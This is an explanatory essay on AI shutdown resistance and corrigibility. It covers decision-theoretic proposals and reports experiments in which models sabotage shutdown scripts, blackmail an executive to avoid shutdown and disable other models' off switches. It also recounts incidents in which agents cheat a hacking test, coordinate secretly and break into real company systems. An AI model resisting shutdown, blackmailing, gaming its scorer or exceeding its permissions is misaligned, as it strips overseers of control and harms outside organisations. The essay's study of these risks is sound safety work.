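Developers can't just make an AI as uncertain as possible about what people want, because an AI that knows too little can't pick out useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the AI has more actions to choose from. They also note that in their game, the robot can learn whether its proposed action is good only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, find out for itself whether the action was good, and then decide whether to take it.

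AI systems could become more resistant to correction as they improve. A system that can predict people's wishes better than they can judge its plans has little to learn from their decisions. If its confidence in its predictions were justified, its refusal to defer might do no harm, but people could not correct it when that confidence was misplaced.

The game also assumes that the robot aims at what is good for the human. An AI that had learned some other goal in training would have no reason to treat her decision to switch it off as evidence about that goal, and her decision would only be an obstacle. Uncertainty about what people want therefore makes an AI safer only if it already aims to do what they want.

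### Making an AI indifferent to the button

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI tried a more direct approach by setting out criteria for a corrigible AI. As Thorstad lists them, the AI should tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should also tend to repair broken safety devices and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

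Their method was *utility indifference*, which adjusts the AI's goal so that it has nothing to gain or lose from shutdown. Suppose an AI expects 10 points from finishing its work and 0 from shutting down when someone presses a button. It then has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the designers instead give it 15 points for shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself, or to behave so alarmingly that someone else does. If they give it exactly 10 points, it has no reason to prevent the button press or to cause it.

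Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result as, at best, a robot that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Indifference is a weak form of safety, because the AI might tolerate shutdown but fail to preserve people's control. If repairing a broken off switch lowered its score by a hundredth of a point, it would leave the switch broken. If a wire to the switch got in the way of its work, it would have a reason to cut the wire. It would also have no reason to give its successor an off switch, and in an intelligence explosion AI systems would design the successors.

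In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an AI agent can be relied on to leave its shutdown button alone only if it has no preference between what it expects to happen with the button pressed and unpressed. He assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. If such an agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one.

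Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. If there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button, leaving it alone is worth 7. Cutting the chance to 10% raises the value to 9.4, and increasing it to 90% lowers the value to 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent the press. If shutdown were worth 16, the agent would do best to press the button itself. An agent that can rank every pair of outcomes leaves the button alone only if the two values are exactly equal, as in Soares's method, and any small change in its situation makes them unequal.

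Thorstad accepts the theorem but denies that it describes an AI that people have asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he says so. The dog's preference depends on whether he has asked. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down might persuade an AI that carrying on would be disastrous, as in the off-switch game, or the AI might care about respecting the request. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't rule this out. But his reply also depends on an assumption, namely that training has produced an AI that cares what people want, at least when they insist.

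### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own solution drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Someone who can't decide between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician usually won't be swayed by an extra dollar of salary for one of them, whereas someone who was exactly indifferent would choose the better-paid career. Philosophers say the undecided person has *incomplete preferences*.

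Thornley wants AI to have no preference between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. It would prefer better work to worse work if both took an hour, or if both took a day, but it would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. He calls this condition "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. Because an early shutdown makes a run shorter, such an AI has no preference that would lead it to prevent or cause one.

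Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to behave this way. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed the end of the game. The training reward fell if an agent kept choosing games of the same length, which encouraged it to vary the length at random. The researchers then measured how evenly it did so:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L) log₂ Pr(L)

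Pr(L) is the probability that the game lasts for L moves, and Σ sums over all possible lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47. The researchers also measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

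Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up much of the value it could obtain. Suppose it can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent would delay the end and collect 100. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, but still gets a perfect score for usefulness because it collects as many coins as possible in whichever game it plays. The gap between the two agents could be made as large as one likes. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

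This drawback arises only when the AI can influence how long it runs, which is also when a developer would worry about resistance. An ordinary agent would prevent its own shutdown for a gain like the extra 99 coins. Still, a company is unlikely to sell an assistant that abandons long jobs at random, so the method would have to let people decide how long the AI runs while keeping the AI neutral about it.

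*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's idea with the off-switch game. It splits each choice into the task and a separate shutdown instruction, which the robot may try to block or cause. One condition is that the robot's preferences about tasks and about shutdown must be independent of each other. A robot that met this condition wouldn't become more eager to stay on because its work had become more valuable. Non-Archimedean utilities are scales on which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

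Thorstad calls the loss of performance from such methods a "safety tax", and thinks developers should find out how strongly AI systems resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept the loss.

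## What AI systems have done against instructions so far

Tests of how strongly AI systems resist shutdown have given very different results depending on how researchers worded the instructions. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations without being asked to. These incidents are better evidence of how AI behaves outside staged tests, but they mostly involved agents exceeding their permissions, and they are weaker evidence of whether an AI would resist correction.

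### Switching off a model during a quiz

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In 2025 it had models request and solve simple maths problems one at a time. After the third problem, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. The researchers had told the models, "If that happens, please allow yourself to be shut down." According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, three OpenAI models sabotaged the shutdown anyway: codex-mini in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time. The researchers saw more resistance when they left out the instruction to allow shutdown.

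Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues later tested thirteen models in this way, and Thorstad summarises their results. With no instruction to accept shutdown, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to shut down even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they stated that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

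Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports the opposite effect for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, since Palisade varied both the wording and the placement of the instruction.

This is the case most like the engineer's agent that blocks her stop command at six o'clock. But the engineer gave her agent a clear deadline, whereas Palisade's models had a task to finish and, in most versions, weren't clearly told which instruction took priority. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that this ambiguity explained the result. For *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), they rebuilt the quiz and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on it 1,000 times with each set of instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model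 immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Complying takes priority, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
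| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes only after it has finished the task | 100% |

This measure is stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage. Many of the failures were fairly innocent, with the model trying to hand in its answers early or save its work, but in some it tried to disable the shutdown.

Gemini behaved much like the robot that has to fetch coffee. Once it had handed in its answers, it accepted shutdown every time. It complied even when it learned that it would be wiped and replaced, which is when a model that valued its own existence should have resisted hardest. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

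The model's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite a warning, this reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably assume the voice is part of the game.

Readers of the post disagreed about what it had shown. One objected that the original warning wasn't very ambiguous, since people told during a maths quiz to let someone take their pen don't usually hide it. Another thought the models had reasoned as the argument from instrumental goals predicts, by protecting their ability to finish a task, and that a stronger tendency to follow instructions had restrained this. This reader argued that developers can add an instruction against each bad behaviour they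 think of, but that won't help with the ones they haven't thought of.

The researcher answered that it matters where the goal comes from. If a sentence in the prompt is enough to make the model give shutdown priority, people still control what the model is trying to do, and it is "a powerful and dangerous tool". A model that carried its own goal from one conversation to the next would be a dangerous agent. The critic replied that this difference matters less than it seems, because an AI that worked out afresh in every conversation that it should avoid shutdown would be about as dangerous as one with a permanent wish to survive.

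The DeepMind researchers have the better case about what the quiz itself shows. It gives almost no evidence of a lasting wish to stay on. It was also a single task with nothing serious at stake, and Thorstad notes that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model. But an off switch that works only with carefully chosen wording is a poor one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own in their version of the quiz, and they do not claim that their wording would work everywhere.

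### Blackmail in an invented company

In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. As Thorstad describes it, the model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

A conflict between the shutdown and an assigned task can't fully explain the result. In one version of Anthropic's study, quoted by a reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, models had no explicit goal and the replacement system had exactly the same goals as they did. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others distrusted what they had read about the replacement, or distrusted the executive because of his affair. Some went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation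 is critical". Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up, but couldn't tell how much each contributed.

Clearer instructions didn't solve the problem either. The forum essay *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* argues that the wording of the prompts explains the blackmail too. But it reports that models still resorted to blackmail, and still let a person die by doing nothing, when the prompt contained explicit safety warnings.

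However, the scenario is very artificial. The emails supply a secret, a threat and a deadline, as a thriller would, and language models have been trained on enough thrillers to guess what is supposed to happen next. The experiment shows that models will sometimes blackmail a person in such a scenario, but it can't show how often they would do so at work, where situations are rarely so neat.

Other researchers have studied how much the wording of such tests affects the results. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found the risk that a model would commit sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. The team added that businesses almost never use prompts with that emphasis.

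Researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz then tested, without any language of that kind, whether models would protect *other* models from shutdown. Their results are harder to explain away. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a record of cooperating well with. These scenes were also staged, and protecting another model is not the same as protecting oneself. But the models had no pressing task that could excuse their actions, and they obstructed a decision that belonged to people.

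### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could hack. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other method would fail. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

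Some of them found a way around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes how it happened. An agent with an apparently impossible task discovered that it could leave notes in a software store that all the agents shared, and left one asking for help. Others found the note and replied. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, sending one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

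According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with tasks they could solve had less reason to look for help.

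Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They didn't submit it because they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to understand and deceive the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

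METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
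| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the scorer was the main reason. These numbers are rough because METR had an AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the reasoning and didn't have time to check the results carefully. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had joined in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators in places. OpenAI also limited the period the investigators could examine.

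About 95% of the 700 agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls an internal prototype never intended for release. The agents were also reading one another's messages. The attack is therefore closer to one model making the same bad decision many times than to 700 separate AI systems each choosing to break the law.

The agents knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another argued for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began soon joined in.

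A few agents refused, and some objected to particular methods. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the plan after another vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 records and found only between three and six in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on.

Like the engineer's agent that used a password it had found, these agents did things no one had allowed. They did this to cheat on a test, which makes it reward hacking as well.

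### Three real organisations in a make-believe test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on 23 July 2026. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a hacking test. The earliest happened in April.

The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic had given them a fictional scenario and told them to find a secret hidden on another machine. The test was supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but the models could reach real computers. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation.

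The Claude models therefore did more or less what they had been told to do, but to the wrong computers. They exceeded their permission in that the three organisations had not agreed to any of this, but even a perfectly obedient agent could have made the same mistake. The case for blaming the models is that a careful agent would have checked that a computer was part of the exercise before breaking into it. Anthropic had switched off its usual monitoring for these tests but not the models' safety training, and this training did not make them cautious enough. The company has said it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

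Companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic have also been affected. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, and METR notes that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

### Bad tests, excessive zeal or aims of their own

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer wrote that interpretations of these incidents differ over how much responsibility lies with the AI itself and how much with the people who instruct it and choose where it runs.

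Faulty testing explains the Anthropic incidents fairly well, and it explains much of what happened at OpenAI. There, people had set impossible tasks, left a gap in the separation between agents, and run the test without the monitoring they used elsewhere. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company also says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

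A faulty test gave the agents the opportunity to attack Hugging Face, but they had still recognised that doing so was out of bounds. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI judged the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Too much eagerness to finish the job may explain the agents' behavior. This fits the shutdown quiz, in which models were mostly trying to submit their answers. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well than it first seems to, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks could not be done and were trying to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, and an agent eager to help it find out would have reported that the task was broken.

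The behaviour more likely came from training. OpenAI found that this complex kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it, as the experiments on reward hacking would suggest. The company is now training models to identify broken tasks and ask for help or stop.

There is also some evidence that agents pursued aims nobody had assigned. According to METR, agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and wrote about helping "peers" and the "collective". Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of success or end their runs. One agent got permission for such an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath". Another, with much of its budget left, hesitated to end its run early, then agreed that the sacrifice was rational.

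Agents with a strong survival instinct would be unlikely to behave like this. But nobody had instructed them to serve a collective of other agents. One of them noted, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." OpenAI thinks the habit of unauthorised communication probably carried over from training that taught agents to work in teams.

The agents also adopted aims from one another with little resistance. One had concluded that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent went ahead as though someone in charge had approved. An aim acquired this way was probably shallow, since it came from a message the agent had just read. But the message board let such aims outlast the agents that started them. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a new agent with a much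 larger budget, and the new agent went on to direct hundreds of others.

### Evidence of lasting resistance

An AI that persistently resisted people would keep an unwanted aim from one situation to the next and work against attempts to change it or switch it off. Very little of this evidence tests for that. In the quiz, resistance usually disappeared when somebody gave clear instructions. In the Anthropic incidents, staff discovered the breaches only by reading the records afterwards, so the models had no correction to resist.

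The Hugging Face case is more informative. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Of the few still working on the attack, some noticed that their login details had stopped working and waited or told the others not to bother. The agents had also worked hard to alter the records of their own actions, but in every case METR saw, they meant to fool the automatic scorer, not the staff. OpenAI's account describes no attempt to stop people from ending the test.

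Correcting the behaviour nevertheless proved difficult. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared software store after agents had overloaded it. This wiped the message board they were using at the time, though OpenAI did not realise what the board meant. By 8 July, agents had a new one. The agent that founded it seems to have come up with the idea by itself, so this was a tendency in the model rather than defiance, and closing one gap in the surrounding software did not remove it. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which would have put them in a much better position to resist their developers if they had wanted to.

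Nobody outside OpenAI has established how far the agents would have gone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether agents would have done something worse under other conditions, and which training produced the behaviour. METR spent six days at OpenAI but covered neither question. The incident is therefore strong evidence that AI agents will knowingly exceed their limits, but we can infer little from it about whether they would fight correction.

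The blackmail scenario and the tests in which models protected one another are the only cases here in which models worked against a human decision to shut an AI down when no assigned task explained their behavior. All of them were staged. A more informative experiment would be to train a goal into a model, instead of stating it in a prompt, and then try to switch the model off. A reader suggested this to the DeepMind researchers who had offered a less worrying explanation of the quiz results, and one of them replied that he would expect stronger resistance.

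## What rapid self-improvement does to human control

Training a goal into a model and then trying to switch that goal off takes time, and an intelligence explosion would leave less time while producing more systems to test. Faster progress makes disobedience harder to notice and undo, and creates more chances for faults to enter successor systems, though it doesn't give an AI a new motive to disobey.

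Rapid self-improvement would give people less time to test each system, and the overseers would be less capable than the systems they oversee. A misaligned system could shape its successors. Bigger jumps in ability would also leave fewer harmless failures to learn from.

### Five years of progress during one review

In the illustrative scenario from Chan and colleagues, a laboratory eventually makes a year's worth of progress every five weeks. A six-month safety review takes about 26 weeks, and in that time the laboratory would make:

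26 / 5 = 5.2 years of progress

By the time the reviewers approved a system, it would be about as outdated as a pre-ChatGPT model from 2021 is in 2026.

Discovering a fault can also take months. The first of the Anthropic break-ins happened in April 2026, but the company didn't find it until late July. At the scenario's pace, the laboratory would have made more than two years of progress before anyone knew. Anthropic investigated but could not identify a single root cause, and it still finds the most worrying behaviour hard to detect before release.

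The five-year figure is based on reviews staying as slow as they are now. AI could run the tests too, and thousands of copies of it might finish in days. But some faults show up only after many people have used a system for months, and managers and governments need time to decide what to do about them. Ord expects the work that creates risks to speed up more than the work that reduces them, including safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's efforts to adapt.

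### Approving what nobody understands

People also have to judge the test results. Conitzer considers an arrangement in which AI does all the work on its successor and people only approve each step. People might understand less and less of the work, yet let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares this to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people will struggle to overrule a superhuman AI that argues an even more capable one is safe.

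However, checking work is usually easier than doing it, as Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. A mathematician can often follow a proof she would never have found on her own, so an overseer need not be as capable as the system being overseen.

Bowkis and colleagues (2026) answer in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment research tasks are harder for people to check. Suppose an AI runs fifty sound experiments on a new model and concludes that together they show the model is safe. The conclusion could still be wrong, even if a human approved it. Developers could train the AI on tasks that people can check and rely on its good judgement carrying over to the others. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, which is a form of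 *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Both approaches still face open research problems.

### Whether obedience survives twenty generations

Developers train each major new model mostly from scratch, so it doesn't inherit obedience directly from its predecessor. It becomes obedient if its training data, rewards and tests are right, and AI systems increasingly help prepare them. A misaligned system could do that work badly or sabotage it. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI might deliberately corrupt every AI after it.

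Suppose, as an invented example, that each generation passes on obedience with probability 0.95, and that obedience never returns once it is lost. The chance that it survives 20 generations is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A process that works 19 times out of 20 would therefore probably fail somewhere along the line. If people catch and repair nine in ten failures, the chance of a lasting failure drops from 5% to 0.5% per generation, and the chance of getting through all 20 becomes:

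0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90

| Failures that people catch and repair | Chance that obedience survives 5 generations | 20 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | Less than 0.01 |
| Half | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Nine in ten | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The calculation includes the number of generations but not how long they take, so 20 slow generations would be just as risky as 20 fast ones if people caught the same share of failures. Speed matters because it leaves people less time to catch failures.

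The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. This is doubtful for two reasons, either of which would make 0.90 too optimistic. A checker that is a copy of the system it checks may miss the faults they share, so its record of catching nine in ten ordinary faults would be weak evidence that it can catch serious ones. A missed failure also makes the next one more likely to be missed, because the faulty system may help build and check its successor.

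But dependence can also improve the odds. The 5% may reflect doubt about whether the training method works at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method never fails and a 50% chance that it has a 10% chance of failing in each generation. The average failure rate is still 5%, but the chance of surviving 20 generations without any repairs is now 0.56. After ten obedient generations, people could be 74% confident that they had the reliable method, provided they could recognise disobedience.

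The failure rate could also fall as AI gets better at alignment. If it started at 5% and halved with every generation, AI would have about a 90% chance of staying obedient, no matter how many generations followed. The outcome therefore depends on whether alignment improves fast enough as capability grows, and no measurement yet shows that it does.

### An AI with a successor problem of its own

An AI with its own goals would also have reason to be wary of its successors. Omohundro expected almost any advanced AI to have a drive to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) questions this because the improved AI might not share the original's goals. If an AI expected its goal to have a 95% chance of surviving each improvement, it would have only a 36% chance of keeping that goal through 20 of them.

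The danger is the same whether the AI builds a separate successor or edits its own code. In a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib argues that an AI whose goals had changed wouldn't want to change them back, because it would now be protecting the new ones. He says an AI might avoid this if it had solved interpretability, the problem of reading a network's internal workings, and could watch for changes in its goals.

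Some improvements, such as running faster or on more chips, hardly threaten an AI's goals, and a simple goal might be easy to pass on to a successor. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs will probably improve themselves once they can, perhaps after learning to understand their own internal settings.

Salib says in a Lawfare podcast that the risk from recursive self-improvement is lower if AI can understand the danger before it can improve itself. This order seems plausible, since a language model can already explain his argument and none has yet built a better successor unaided.

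But in a laboratory, people decide whether to build a successor. An obedient AI would build it when told to, even at risk to its own goals. An AI that cared enough about its goals to disobey could refuse, which would slow the explosion, or it could accept the job and secretly try to give the successor its own goals. Salib's argument is therefore a reason to expect less runaway self-improvement by misaligned AI, but also to watch for sabotage when such an AI works on its replacement.

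### Only one chance to get it right

The obedience of earlier AI generations may not show how a much more capable one will behave. In a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Adler quotes in a review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After it, an attempt to kill everyone would succeed. Developers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it on the first try.

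Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, supports this with examples from engineering. NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive software updates by radio, so engineers could fix some faults after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. An AI's corrigibility similarly lets developers correct its other faults, but if corrigibility itself fails, they may have no way to restore it.

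NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, after 11 months in space. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked and collected in a way that tests on Earth had missed because they didn't reproduce zero gravity. Yudkowsky expects the gap between test and reality to be far wider for superintelligence, because people can survive a failed test only if the AI is too weak to kill them. A capable AI might also be able to tell a test from reality. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

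Yudkowsky claims that experiments on weaker AI won't teach us enough, and that a mistake at the decisive moment would be irreversible. He doesn't claim that the experiments would teach us nothing, or that a superintelligence would win instantly.

### Gradual change and usable warnings

In 2022, Christiano agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but he expected them to learn a great deal beforehand. He thought AI would improve itself by doing research much as people do, and would get better at it gradually. He expected that before any AI could invent a decisive weapon, others would have done slightly less impressive things. He also thought an AI could not easily hide its abilities, since training rewards impressive results and so selects against systems that hold back.

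He also saw no need for one big leap from weak AI to very strong AI. Developers could keep training and correcting their systems as the systems became more capable. They could also study problems such as deception in advance by producing them on purpose, as Anthropic later did with its reward-seeking model.

Gradual change can still be fast. In 2022, Christiano thought there was a real chance that AI would go from having a large impact to transforming the world within months. He also expected that companies could sell useful AI without solving alignment, so warnings might not force anyone to act. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* adds that progress could be smooth until AI can do research by itself and then jump to superintelligence, because the process may be hard to stop at that point.

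MIRI cites the board game Go as a precedent for a jump in AI capability. Within about a year, AI went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing against itself millions of times, without the slow experiments that AI research sometimes needs.

In 2026, AI misbehaved visibly before it could overpower people, as Christiano had predicted. OpenAI could still cut off its agents when it discovered that they would attack outside companies, and it changed its training as a result. But Anthropic's checks had missed comparable problems, so developers can't count on finding them in time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes the remaining disagreement as quantitative, since it concerns how much of what people learn from weaker AI carries over to stronger AI. People can't estimate that from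 stories about space probes.

An intelligence explosion would make the answer less favourable. If a laboratory studies a model closely every six months, each model it studies is half a year of progress ahead of the last at today's pace. In the five-week scenario, each would be five years of progress ahead, and many failures that might have served as warnings would happen between studies or not at all.

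Christiano has become more worried about this. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he has long believed AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), its safety and security committee.

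*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* describes a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". It gives subjective probabilities of 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. It also says that fully automating AI research could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than researchers have made since they invented the Transformer nearly a decade ago.

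In 2022 he already believed that AI had a good chance of disempowering humanity. He has mostly changed his view of how soon and how fast the danger will come. Back then, he emphasised that AI would speed up alignment research as well as AI progress. He now writes that an intelligence explosion would make alignment harder and quickly raise the stakes of failure. He still thinks developers can do a lot to reduce the risk, including by slowing down.

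### Letting AI do the alignment work

If alignment research sped up as much as the rest of AI research, people would lose less control over AI. Anthropic tested a limited version of this idea in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

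Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, looked at its score and tried again. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by experienced human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents submitted more than 150 attempts in one run.

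The researchers then tested whether a weaker AI could align a stronger one, which is the case that matters most in an intelligence explosion. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that Sonnet closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. An AI can therefore do a large part of the measurable alignment work on a stronger model.

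The gaps in the tests are a bigger problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper, acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also doesn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning. The method needs a test for each fault, so somebody has to know about the fault first. Few people would have thought to test for anything like the Hugging Face attack before it happened.

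The agents cheated in 2.4% of about 1,600 recorded attempts. Some resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, while others imitated the test in their training data or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The reviewer was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have shared blind spots with the agents. Adding more agents may not help, since Anthropic found in a separate study that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

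Conitzer objects to automating alignment research completely, which he calls "a contradiction in terms". Building the AI that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did. The plan might succeed if that AI was aligned, but if it wasn't, nobody would be left to correct it. He considers relying on full automation to keep people safe a "Hail Mary", though he welcomes some help from AI.

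His objection doesn't apply to Anthropic's experiment, where people chose the faults, the tests and the rules. It would apply if progress became too fast or too complicated for people to keep making those choices. Conitzer doubts that people could stay involved in a real intelligence explosion, even if the AI tried to help them. He also notes that leading models have recently failed in ways he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated.

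### What the explosion might produce

In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, and joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person dropped out because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes.

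Conitzer thinks the answers varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels:

1. AI becomes a much stronger version of what exists now. It hacks systems and proves theorems with ease, but it affects the physical world only through existing connections.
2. AI acts directly in the physical world, for example by running factories that build robots, but still reasons in terms people can understand.
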